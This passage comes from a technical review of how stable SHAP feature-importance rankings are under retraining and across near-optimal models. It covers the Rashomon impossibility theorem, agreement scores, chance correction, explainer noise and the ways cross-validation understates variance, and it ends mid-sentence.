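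Averaging can also increase the credit given to a feature that doesn't affect the outcome. When two features were correlated at 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, DASH gave the inactive feature 8.9% of the credit, compared with 6.8% for the tuned model. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

Averaging across near-optimal models also hides their disagreement. In the two-feature example, averaging evenly over every t from −0.3 to 0.7 gives a mean of 0.2, so x₁ comes first every time. A reader who sees only that ranking cannot tell that some near-optimal models put x₂ first. A pool with more models that favour x₂ could produce an equally stable ranking with x₂ first.

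### The impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues prove that no method of ranking correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, for instance its mean absolute SHAP value. They define the properties as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
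- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j is more important than k in some model f and less important than k in another model f′.

A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must then also place j above k for f′. But f′ gives more importance to k, so a ranking faithful to f′ must place k above j, which is a contradiction. Starting with k above j leads to the same contradiction with f.

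Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, so the only question is when the assumption holds. In an appendix, they concede that the conflict between a constant ranking and disagreeing models "is just the definition of the Rashomon property". The definition doesn't require accuracy, so f and f′ could be bad models.

A separate theorem shows that near-optimal models can rank features j and k in opposite orders under two conditions. Swapping the two features must leave the distribution of the data unchanged, and swapping these inputs in any model in the class must give a model that is also in the class. Then, for every model that ranks j above k, another model with the same loss ranks k above j. If the true weights in the linear example were both 1, the models with weights (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3) would be such a pair.

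Caraker and colleagues make the stronger claim that any randomised training method that treats features symmetrically will produce each order half the time whenever the correlation is above zero. Their proof needs the features to have interchangeable roles in the data, which correlation alone does not guarantee. For example, with true weights of 1.2 and 0.8, least squares on 100,000 random rows will practically always rank x₁ first. They also describe one step of the proof, the argument that exact ties have zero probability, as informal.

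In simulations, they trained boosted trees repeatedly on two correlated features and recorded how often the features' order flipped. With equal effects, it flipped about half of the time at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.99. When the effects differed by 0.2, it never flipped at a correlation of 0.7, but flipped 19% of the time at 0.8 and 48% at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, the rate was still 50% for differences of 0.3 and 0.5, which lie either side of the 0.4 in the linear example. However, their second set of simulations found no flips at the same correlation of 0.9 and difference of 0.2, so the exact boundary between stable and unstable pairs is uncertain.

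### The survey of 77 datasets

The 68% figure for datasets with unstable rankings, mentioned earlier, comes from a survey in which Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of the 77 datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 in the opposite order from the majority. All but six datasets had at least one pair this strongly correlated. Rankings were unstable in 93% of datasets with 20 or more features and in 35% of those with fewer.

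The survey describes the 68% as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models would detect a pair with a true minority share of 10% only 32% of the time. But a single pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, and by the survey's calculations, a pair with a true minority share of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they behaved independently, the chance that at least one would cross it would be about 90%. The survey may therefore overstate instability in datasets with many features, where it found the highest rates.

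### What the theorem does not cover

Correlated features do not always have an unstable order. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found three strongly correlated pairs of features, none of which had an unstable order. One pair was the borrower's age and length of credit history, with a correlation of 0.86. Age had about three times the importance of credit history, so retraining did not reverse their order.

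The theorem also applies only to the order within a correlated group. In simulated data with a within-group correlation of 0.9, two features from the same group swapped places in 48% of comparisons between seeds, compared with under 2% for features from different groups. A list that treats each group as one item, or reports ties within it, avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness.

The proof also doesn't give the size of the disagreement. With further assumptions, Caraker and colleagues derive that in boosted trees the feature chosen first should receive 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others in its group, or 5.26 times at ρ = 0.9. When they counted how often the trees split on each feature, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

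The theorem does not involve sample size or folds, so it has no direct implication for internal variability. Caraker and colleagues compared the two kinds of variability in an experiment on the breast cancer data. When they changed only the seed, which altered the rows that each tree sampled from a fixed training set, 67 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable. When they fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable.

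They also found that XGBoost is deterministic when it does not sample rows or columns. Without sampling, all 50 of their models trained on the same data had identical rankings, whatever the seed. An analyst who measured relative variability by changing seeds would have found none, although turning off sampling does not remove any model from the Rashomon set.

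## How is agreement between rankings scored, and how much disagreement is noise?

Counting unstable pairs of features, as Caraker and colleagues did, requires dozens of fitted models. Most studies have fewer and usually compare rankings two at a time, using an agreement score that measures how alike the two are. The common scores can differ widely for the same two rankings, and several are high even when the order is random. Some of the disagreement between rankings may also be explainer noise, which appears even when neither the data nor the model changes.

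### Scoring one pair of rankings

Suppose four features, A to D, have mean absolute SHAP values of (10, 3, 2, 1) in one model and (10, 1, 2, 3) in another. The first ranking is A, B, C, D and the second is A, D, C, B. Both rankings put A first, but the order of the other three features is reversed.

Top-k overlap is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. For the top-2 lists {A, B} and {A, D}, the overlap is 1/2. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, which gives 1/3. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, report that practitioners see a disagreement when two explanations have different top features or the same top features in a different order. Neither score detects a difference in order. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives a formula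 for a stricter score, rank agreement, which counts only the features that hold the same position in both lists. For the lists A, B, C and B, C, A, the top-3 overlap is 1 and the rank agreement is 0.

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ use the whole ranking. For τ, the analyst takes every pair of features, subtracts the number of pairs in opposite orders from the number in the same order, and divides by the total number of pairs. In the example, the three pairs that include A keep their order and the other three reverse, so τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0. Spearman's ρ depends on how far each feature moves:

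ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δⱼ² / (d(d² − 1)),

where δⱼ is the difference between feature j's two ranks and d is the number of features. B and D each move two places, so ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a compromise that covers the whole ranking but gives the top more weight. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) defines it as a weighted sum of the overlaps at every depth, which is the same as

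RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(ℓ−1) A_ℓ, summed over ℓ = 1, 2, 3, …

where A_ℓ is the top-ℓ overlap and p is a number between 0 and 1 called the persistence. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. When both rankings contain the same d features, the overlap is 1 at depth d and beyond. Hwang and colleagues set p to 1 − 1/d, which is 0.75 for four features. The overlaps in the example are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, and RBO is 0.86.

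The table adds two versions of cosine similarity, which compares the importance values themselves. The last column gives each score's average over all 24 ways of assigning the second model's four values to the features.

| Score | The two models | Average for a random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top-2 Jaccard index | 0.33 | 0.39 |
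| RBO, p = 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Cosine | 0.965 | 0.56 |
| Cosine, each importance weighted by itself | 0.994 | 0.32 |

These models appear to have no overall agreement when scored with τ, but they appear almost identical when scored with the weighted cosine.

### Why the weighted cosine is so high

The cosine similarity of two importance vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = Σ uⱼvⱼ / (√Σuⱼ² × √Σvⱼ²).

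In the example, the numerator is 100 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 110 and the denominator is 114. Feature A contributes 100 of the 110, so the order of the other three features hardly affects the fraction.

Poiret and colleagues introduced a weighted cosine so that unimportant features would count for less, because a model may order those features more or less randomly. They multiply each absolute SHAP value by a weight before taking the cosine. They describe the weight as the feature's mean absolute SHAP value across all samples, but the printed formula averages over the K features, which gives every feature in a model the same weight. This constant cancels out of the cosine, so the printed formula gives the same result as the unweighted cosine, 0.965 in the example.

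If the weights follow the text and the analyst applies them to mean absolute SHAP values, each importance is effectively squared. The vectors become (100, 9, 4, 1) and (100, 1, 4, 9), and A now contributes 10,000 of the 10,034 in the numerator. The score rises to 0.994. B, C and D are already in fully reversed order, so rearranging their values could not lower the score further.

The score can also be low when two rankings are identical. Importances of (10, 9, 8, 7) and (10, 3, 2, 1) put the features in the same order, but the plain cosine of the two vectors is 0.82 and the self-weighted cosine is 0.72. Cosine similarity is a reasonable measure of whether two models divide importance among features in similar proportions, but a poor measure of whether they rank the features in the same order, especially when one feature dominates.

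### Agreement expected by chance

Two random rankings of d features share, on average, a fraction k/d of their top k. Poiret and colleagues report top-5 overlap on five datasets. One of these, COMPAS, covers criminal reoffending and has 7 features, so the overlap expected by chance is 5/7, or 0.71. The overlap can't fall below 0.6, because two lists of five drawn from seven features must have at least three in common. On their dataset with 30 features, the overlap expected by chance is 0.17.

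Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index that corrects for this. For two lists of k features that share o of them, *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) gives it as

(o·d − k²) / (k(d − k)).

The index is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. Two top-five lists that share four features score 0.30 when there are 7 features in total, while two that share only three score 0.52 when there are 30. The top-two lists in the four-feature example score 0.

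RBO needs a similar adjustment. With the persistence that Hwang and colleagues chose, the average RBO of two random rankings of d features is 1 − (1 − 1/d)^d, which is 0.65 for ten features and stays above 0.63 for any number of features. RBO also can't reach zero, because two rankings of the same features always agree completely at full depth.

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ average zero for random rankings of any length, but individual values vary widely when there are few features. With four features, 11 of the 24 possible orders have a ρ of at least 0.2 with any given ranking.

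In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) list five properties they consider essential in a stability measure, including correction for chance. They found 15 measures in use for sets of selected features, none of which had all five. They also warn that with so many to choose from, researchers may come to favour the one that makes their method look most stable.

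Agreement above chance is weak evidence that rankings are stable, because two models that predict well have both learned from the same data. Their rankings should be more alike than random ones even if they differ on most of the features a reader cares about.

### Rankings with many unimportant features

In long rankings, most of the comparisons used to compute τ and ρ involve features near the bottom. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or surface transport. They used 47 features, 43 of which were yes-or-no indicators for things such as destination country. Of the 1,081 pairs of features, 80% contain no feature from the top five.

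Balfaqih and Arief compared SHAP rankings from 20 retrainings of each model, each on a new random split of the data. Logistic regression was the most stable model by Spearman's ρ, with an average of 0.92, while the random forest and gradient boosting averaged 0.76 to 0.79. But the two tree-based models were the most stable by the Jaccard index of the top five features, at 0.80 for boosting and 0.76 for the forest. Balfaqih and Arief explain that the tree-based models gave many features almost no importance, and that the order of those features varied between retrainings.

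Between different models, ρ ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, but the top-5 Jaccard index averaged 0.44 and fell to 0.11 for one pair. The correlation was high because most of the 47 features had little importance in every model.

Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's importances over the 20 retrainings before comparing models, which removed much of the noise, but they used single runs to compare retrainings. The higher correlations between models therefore don't show that changing the model affected the ranking less than retraining it. Comparing internal and relative variability requires the same score and the same amount of averaging for both.

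### How much comes from the explainer

Hwang and colleagues measured how much explanations change with the model's training seed and with the explainer's background sample. For the first, they trained the model with five seeds and kept the explainer's settings fixed. For the second, they kept one trained model and used five seeds to draw the 100 background rows. Five runs make ten pairs, so each explained row gave ten comparisons for each source of variation. They split every dataset into five folds but analysed only the first, so the experiment varied seeds, not folds, and doesn't measure internal variability.

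The experiments used five kinds of model: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks. The table shows how often a row's three most important features changed between two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same trained model. The figures are for the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data, which had the highest rates under random background sampling.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Top 3 changed | Larger source of disagreement |
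|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | Model seed, in general |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | Model seed, in general |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | Explainer seed |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Explainer seed |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that models vary more between seeds when they have little training data. The background sample was 100 rows for every dataset, so explainer noise would not be expected to shrink in the same way as datasets grew. This probably explains why explainer noise was the larger source of disagreement on the two large datasets. They also note exceptions for some models on the small datasets.

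To judge whether a difference was large, they compared it with differences generated at random. For the top-3 lists and RBO, they used the Mallows model, which generates random variants of a central ranking. A variant's probability is proportional to q raised to the number of feature pairs it orders differently from the central ranking. They tried q = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and used the smallest of the three average distances between variants as the threshold. This comparison is stricter than one with unrelated random rankings because the variants share a common order.

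The threshold for the ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors of SHAP values, came from a Dirichlet model that randomly divides a fixed total of 0.4 among the features. On average, about a third of the features receive most of the total. The threshold was set to the smallest typical distance over a range of settings.

The percentage of comparisons above the ℓ2 threshold rounded to zero for every dataset and model, while the percentage above the top-3 Jaccard threshold reached 49% (see table). Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability because small changes in SHAP values can reorder features whose values are close together.

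The thresholds also explain much of the contrast. By their formula, the ℓ2 threshold for Give Me Some Credit is about 0.125. SHAP values from a random background differed from those computed with the full training set by 0.006 to 0.010 on average, so two such runs would be at most about 0.02 apart on average. The Jaccard threshold is below the smallest possible change in a top-3 list, so replacing one feature always exceeds it. The 49% is therefore how often the list changed, and the 0% means that no more than a few changes in SHAP values were very large.

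Still, some of the changes would matter to a reader. The FT-Transformer's top feature differed in 43% of comparisons between runs on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 4% on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes. The rejected loan applicant described earlier, whose two explanations shared no top-3 feature, was an extreme case from German Credit. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

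Increasing the background sample from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the rate of top-3 changes on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows cut the rate to about zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of the neural networks' lists still changed with the full background, because Kernel SHAP was sampling only 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets of 16 features. With ten features or fewer, 1,024 samples are enough to cover every subset.

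Another way to reduce the noise is to replace the background with K-means cluster centres, as Balfaqih and Arief did with 25 centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs much more alike but changed the result. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random background rows. The cluster centres are a different background distribution, and the resulting change can't be detected from the agreement between runs.

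These rates are for single predictions. A SHAP ranking averages over many rows, so errors that are independent from row to row largely cancel. Errors from sampling the background data cancel only partly, because SHAP software normally uses the same background sample for every row. An analyst can measure the remaining noise by recomputing the ranking several times on one fitted model with new explainer seeds. If those rankings agree no better than rankings from different folds or different models, the experiment gives no evidence that changing the data or the model affected the ranking.

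### Confidence intervals for the ranks of one model

Even with exact SHAP values, a ranking depends on which rows the analyst explains. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) repeatedly drew 50 rows and ranked the seven features of the same trained model, which predicts bicycle hire. One order appeared in 69.4% of the draws. Another, with working day and month swapped in fourth and fifth place, appeared in 29.1%.

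Their method gives each feature a range of plausible ranks:

1. For every pair of features, a paired t-test checks whether one has a larger mean absolute SHAP value than the other across the explained rows.
2. A correction such as Holm's method raises the p-values to allow for the number of tests.
3. A feature's best plausible rank is 1 plus the number of features that are significantly more important. Its worst is d minus the number that are significantly less important.

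At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true ranks, which are the ranks the features would get if the analyst could explain the same model's predictions for unlimited rows from the same population.

In the earlier four-patient example, where lactate ranked above pressure, the differences in absolute SHAP value (lactate minus pressure) were −1, 7, −2 and 4. Their average is 2, but they vary so much that the t-statistic is 0.94, below the 3.18 needed with four patients. Both features therefore get the rank range 1 to 2. About 20 patients with the same average difference and spread would be enough to put lactate first.

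In simulations with a 90% coverage target, the ranges contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so they are wider than necessary. Neuhof and Benjamini also caution that coverage can fail when a few rows have extremely large SHAP values.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, mainly study the other source of error, SHAP's random sampling of feature subsets, although their tests also apply to averages over rows. They test whether the top feature is truly more important than all the others, then whether the second is more important than those below it, and so on, stopping at the first non-significant result. The places confirmed by then are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. The tests account for the winner being chosen from the same data, so they need no correction for every pair of features, and they usually confirmed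 more places than Neuhof and Benjamini's method.

Goldwasser and Hooker explained 30 predictions of a neural network trained on the German Credit data, 50 times each. At α = 0.05, they couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions. They also offer algorithms that keep sampling until the top K features pass the test or the computing budget runs out. These algorithms can stabilize the explainer's output for one model and one background distribution, but they don't involve fitting another model.

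Neuhof and Benjamini extend their method to retrained models. They trained random forests on different samples of 3,000 rows from the COMPAS data, measured importance by shuffling each feature's values rather than by SHAP, and treated each forest as one observation. The rank ranges were wide with 10 forests and narrower with 40. These ranges describe the ranking by average importance over all such forests, and training more forests makes the estimate of that average more precise without making individual forests more alike. The method also assumes that observations are independent, but models from overlapping cross-validation folds are not.

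Narrow ranges for one fitted model don't show how features would rank in other near-optimal models. In the earlier example with two features correlated at 0.99, x₁ ranked first in the best model and x₂ ranked first in the near-optimal model with weights of 0.7 and 1.3. With 50 explained rows, the t-statistic for the difference in importance would be about 8 in both models. The method would confirm both orders with high confidence, and each would be correct for its own model.

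## How is variation across folds measured, and what does it miss?

Neuhof and Benjamini's rank ranges for a single model say nothing about retraining. To measure internal variability, analysts usually compare the models that cross-validation produces. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the modelling procedure, including the rules for data cleaning, the tuning method and the random seed.
2. Set aside the evaluation rows and draw the background data.
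3. Split the remaining rows into k folds and run the procedure k times, leaving out a different fold each time.
4. Compute SHAP values from each of the k models for the same evaluation rows, with the same background data and explainer settings.
5. Average the absolute SHAP values for each feature and rank the features within each model.
6. Calculate an agreement score for every pair of rankings.

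Five folds give ten pairs of rankings, and ten folds give 45. Studies usually report the average score over all pairs, sometimes with a standard deviation. The standard deviation is not a standard error, because with five folds the ten scores come from only five models. The average can also hide a large change in one feature's rank when the other ranks barely change.

### Which rows to explain

Many studies skip the second step and explain each model on its own held-out fold. This uses all the data, but the evaluation rows change along with the model.

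In the earlier four-patient example, suppose patients A and C form one fold and B and D the other, and both training runs produce the same model. On the first fold, pressure has a mean absolute SHAP value of 3.5 and lactate has 2. On the second, pressure has 2.5 and lactate has 8. The two rankings are opposite, and an analyst would record this as instability under retraining even though the model was the same.

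Explaining all the models on one common test set removes this problem, since any peculiarity of the test rows affects every model. However, those rows can't be used for training, and the result describes only those rows. If data are too scarce for a separate test set, the analyst can explain every model's predictions on the whole dataset. This also keeps the evaluation rows fixed, but most of them will have been in each model's training data.

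Ranking features on held-out folds tends to lower the agreement between rankings, but the overlap between training sets raises it, so a reported agreement score may be too low or too high.

### Why folds understate sampling variation

With n rows and k folds, each training set has n(k − 1)/k rows. Any two training sets leave out different folds, so they share n(k − 2)/k rows. This is (k − 2)/(k − 1) of each training set, or 75% for five folds and 89% for ten.

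Suppose that a feature's importance behaves like an average, with each training row contributing its own small amount. The importances from two training sets then have a correlation equal to the fraction of rows they share. If several values have the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ with one another, their expected sample variance is σ²(1 − ρ). This gives

variance across folds = σ² × [1 − (k − 2)/(k − 1)] = σ²/(k − 1),

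where σ² is the variance across fresh samples of the same size as the training sets. Five folds show a quarter of that variance and ten folds a ninth, so the standard deviations are a half and a third of what they should be. Switching from five folds to ten makes any such ranking look more stable, even though nothing about the data or the procedure has improved.

The effect on agreement scores is large. The table shows what an analyst would see on average for a long list of features that all have the same true importance, and so have no real order. This assumes that sampling errors are normally distributed and independent between features.

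| | Five folds | Ten folds | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rows shared by two models | 75% | 89% | 0% |
| Chance that two models order a given pair differently | 23% | 15% | 50% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0 |

Feature rankings can have a Spearman correlation of 0.88 across ten folds even when their order is pure noise. In that case, all of the agreement comes from the training rows the models share.

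### When the learner is unstable

Some learners do not behave like averages. For example, when a decision tree chooses its first split between two nearly tied features, the effect of adding one row depends on which other rows are present. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) handles such cases by dividing an estimate into the effects of single rows, the extra effects of pairs, then of triples, and so on. The paper studies estimates of predictive performance, but the same division works for a feature's importance, which is also a function of the training rows.

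Two models share the joint effect of r rows only if all r rows are in both training sets. If the rows are all in one training set, the probability that they are all in the other is about [(k − 2)/(k − 1)]^r. With ten folds, this is 89% for single rows, 79% for pairs and 31% for groups of ten. If joint effects of ten rows dominated, the variance across folds would therefore be 69% of the variance across fresh samples, compared with 11% if single-row effects dominated.

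Folds therefore understate variation the most when an estimate behaves like an average. If the evaluation rows stay fixed, the fresh-sample variance is between one and k − 1 times the expected variance across folds. An analyst can estimate this range from the observed variance across folds, but a variance estimated from five or ten values has considerable error.

The range applies to importances, not directly to ranks. A rank changes only when two importances change order, so a feature far ahead of the rest can keep first place even if its importance varies widely.

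### What one run of cross-validation can't show

To narrow the range, the analyst would need to know how correlated the folds' results are, which can't be determined from a single run. For prediction error, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved the corresponding result in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

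Their analysis shows that the variance depends on the variance of the error on a single row, the covariance between the errors on two rows in the same test fold, and the covariance γ between the errors on two rows in different folds. The common shortcut treats the k fold errors as independent. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) shows that γ determines the bias of this shortcut, which underestimates the variance by γ when γ is positive. In the earlier conference version of their paper, Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) confirm with numerical experiments that the shortcut's estimates can be far too small.

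Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, studied repeated random splits into training and test rows instead of folds. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) quotes their finding that no general unbiased estimator of the variance exists here either, among those that combine the losses linearly or quadratically. They proposed an approximate correction. For J splits, the naive variance of the average score is the sample variance divided by J. Their corrected version multiplies the sample variance by

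1/J + (test rows)/(training rows).

With 50 splits into 80% training and 20% test rows, the multiplier rises from 0.02 to 0.27. More splits reduce only the first term, so the corrected variance never falls below a quarter of the sample variance.

These theorems concern prediction error, but the same problem arises for importances. The analyst can use the k correlated values to estimate σ²(1 − ρ), but not σ² and ρ separately. The factor of k − 1 is consistent with the theorems because it relies on an assumption about ρ that holds only for estimates that behave like averages.

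### Repeats, bootstrap samples and disjoint halves

Repeated cross-validation runs cross-validation several times, with new random folds each time. O'Connell and Speiser separate the variance of a cross-validated estimate into sampling variance, which comes from the data, and split noise, which comes from the random assignment of rows to folds. Designs with the same training fraction differ only in split noise, so repetition can't reduce the sampling variance. Repetition also doesn't reveal more of the variation in rankings, because two training sets from different repeats of five-fold cross-validation share 80% of their rows on average, slightly more than two from the same repeat.

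A bootstrap sample draws n rows from the dataset with replacement, so some rows appear several times and about 37% are left out. Disjoint halves are two training sets with no rows in common. The table compares the designs for a feature importance that behaves like an average. Its last column gives half the average squared difference in importance between two refits, divided by the variance of the importance across fresh samples of n rows.

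| Design | Size of each training set | Rows shared by two training sets | Variance shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds | 0.8n | 75% | 0.31 |
| Ten folds | 0.9n | 89% | 0.12 |
| Five folds, different repeats | 0.8n | 80% | 0.25 |
| Bootstrap | n draws, about 0.63n distinct rows | 63% of distinct rows | 1 |
| Disjoint halves | 0.5n | 0% | 2 |

The bootstrap shows the right amount of variation here because the number of copies of each row varies between samples. This may not hold for flexible learners, which can fit repeated rows too closely. Repeated rows also interfere with tuning by cross-validation inside a bootstrap sample, because copies of the same row can land in both the training and test parts.

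Models trained on disjoint halves of the data are independent, so comparing their rankings requires no assumption about overlap between training sets. But the comparison measures how much the ranking varies at half the sample size, which is usually more than at full size. Each split also gives only one pair of models. Repeating the split and averaging gives a steadier estimate, although pairs from different splits share data.

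Ordinary cross-validation has no unbiased variance estimator, but some other resampling designs do. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) finds cases in which the average error over all possible training sets of a given size has one.

### Fold correlations in applied studies

Several applied papers from 2026 report fold correlations near 0.9. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) used LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, to detect attacks in network traffic. They computed SHAP rankings on each of five held-out folds. The Spearman correlation between folds averaged 0.94, 0.91 and 0.84 on three datasets, and they describe the attributions as reproducible.

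All three figures are above the 0.73 that equally important features would give, so the rankings probably contain a real order. The evidence is weaker for the paper's new features, 7 to 12 measures of how irregular the traffic is. The average correlations among these features alone were between 0.57 and 0.66. For lists this short, equally important features would average about 0.66 to 0.69 if their importances behaved like averages. Bouke and colleagues attribute the variation to correlations among the new features, which can swap ranks without changing the overall profile.

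On each of these three datasets, LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and a random forest had F1 scores (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) within 0.4 percentage points of one another. XGBoost scored highest on two of the datasets, but the fold correlations are for LightGBM only.

The diabetes study described earlier, *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis*, has the same gap. Its averages of 0.92 and 0.88 for Kendall's τ are well above 0.54, the value for equally important features, but both are for an ensemble that fuses four boosting models. On the larger dataset, the ensemble's accuracy was 94.83%, and one of its components, a plain gradient boosting machine, reached 94.67%. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the study doesn't report how the plain model ranks the features.

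Ebinezer and Krishna (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost, Bi-GRU with attention*, report an average Spearman correlation of 0.91 over five folds for insurance fraud. They trained three kinds of model but do not say which one the figure describes. They list one correlation per fold without saying what they compared each fold with. The 4,000 claims are simulated, and the paper gives AUCs of about 0.98 in one table and below 0.70 in another, so the result is weak evidence.

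When a study tests one model, a high correlation between feature rankings from different folds supports only the claim that the procedure ranks features similarly when about a quarter of its training rows change.

How often a feature ranks near the top can differ widely between two models. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, used 21 features to predict recovery in 88 patients after hip-fracture surgery. They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times and recorded how often each feature was among the top five on the held-out patients. For recovery in daily activities, platelet count was in the top five in 90% of the 50 folds with XGBoost, but in only 32% with a random forest. A feature picked at random would be in the top five 24% of the time.

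The two models' AUCs were 0.624 and 0.601, and no statistical test showed a significant difference between them. A reader who saw only the XGBoost results would think platelet count was a stable predictor. Chen and colleagues note the discrepancy and suggest that boosting and random forests distribute importance differently among correlated features. Both models predict poorly, so the example supports distrusting a fold frequency more than it supports any particular ranking.

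The study compares AUCs with a t-test corrected for the overlap between training sets. It makes no such correction for the top-five frequencies, even though all 50 folds come from the same 88 patients.

### Twenty refits of a gene-expression workflow

Rankings can differ even when training sets overlap. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) reconstructed Lewis and Kemp's 2021 workflow for predicting from gene activity whether a tumour would resist radiation. The data cover 22,835 genes in 915 tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. Bensmail ran the workflow on 20 random splits, each with 732 tumours for training and 183 for testing, and listed the 50 genes with the highest mean absolute SHAP values in each refit.

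Two refits shared about 80% of their training patients but, on average, only about nine of their top 50 genes, a Jaccard index of 0.099. Random lists would share about 0.1 genes, so the models had found some common signal. But even if all the genes were equally important, two refits with this much overlap in patients would share roughly 15 genes, assuming the estimated importances behaved like averages with normal errors. The workflow is evidently an unstable learner of the kind described above.

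The refits had a mean AUC of 0.813, ranging from 0.745 to 0.883, while Lewis and Kemp reported 0.85. To check whether the reconstruction was at fault, Bensmail repeated the analysis on a separately processed version of the data and obtained a Jaccard index of 0.097.

Researchers often deal with such variation by averaging the importances over all refits and publishing the top-ranked features. Bensmail did this for the 20 refits and listed the top 50 genes. At most 23 of these genes were in any single refit's top 50, and none was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. On average, a listed gene was in the top 50 of 7.4 refits.

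Longer lists seemed to agree better. With 500 genes per refit, the Jaccard index rose to 0.577, so two lists shared about 366 genes. Bensmail attributes the rise to list length, but two random lists of 500 would share only about 11. At this length, the closest refit contained only 28% of the averaged list, so most of the genes the refits shared must have had very little importance. The lists may have overlapped because each model used fewer than 500 genes and the software filled the remaining places with unused genes in the same arbitrary order each time.

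### Separating the change of model from the change of patients

Each refit explained its own test patients, so the low agreement could have come from the patients and not the models. Bensmail separated the two without refitting anything. The 183-patient test sets were random draws and therefore overlapped, with a median of 37 patients in common. This made three comparisons possible, each with the same number of patients per ranking:

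| Comparison | Jaccard index of the top 50, 40 patients |
|---|---|
| Same refit, two separate groups of patients | 0.887 |
| Two refits, same patients | 0.108 |
| Two refits, separate groups of patients | 0.099 |

Matching the number of patients matters because smaller groups give noisier importances, and noise alone lowers the overlap. The first comparison shows that 40 patients were enough for a nearly repeatable list. Changing the model reduced the overlap to about 0.1, whether or not the patients changed. Only 60 of the 190 pairs of refits had enough test patients in common for groups of 40. All 190 pairs had enough for groups of 20, which gave almost the same results (0.856, 0.097 and 0.103).

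The choice of evaluation rows therefore explains very little of the disagreement in this workflow. It could matter more elsewhere, such as in the hip-fracture study, where each fold held out 17 or 18 patients. Repeated cross-validation and random splits allow the second comparison, but ordinary k-fold cross-validation doesn't, because no patient is in two held-out folds.

The second comparison holds only the explained patients fixed. The two refits used different training patients, and may also have differed in their tuned settings or in the randomness of training. The fall from 0.887 to 0.108 combines the effects of all these differences, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would change between different models trained on the same patients.

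## How is variation across near-optimal models measured?

To measure relative variability, the analyst keeps the training rows fixed and changes the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a loss, the held-out rows on which to measure it, and a tolerance ε.
2. Train a pool of candidate models on the same training rows.
3. Keep every candidate whose measured loss is within ε of the best one's.
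4. Explain the remaining models on the same evaluation rows, with the same background data and output scale, then rank the features and score every pair of rankings as for folds. Also record the highest and lowest rank that each feature receives.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing ε and the pool, because they decide which models the analyst compares.

### Choosing the tolerance

"Within 5% of the best" can mean several things. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, write the tolerance as

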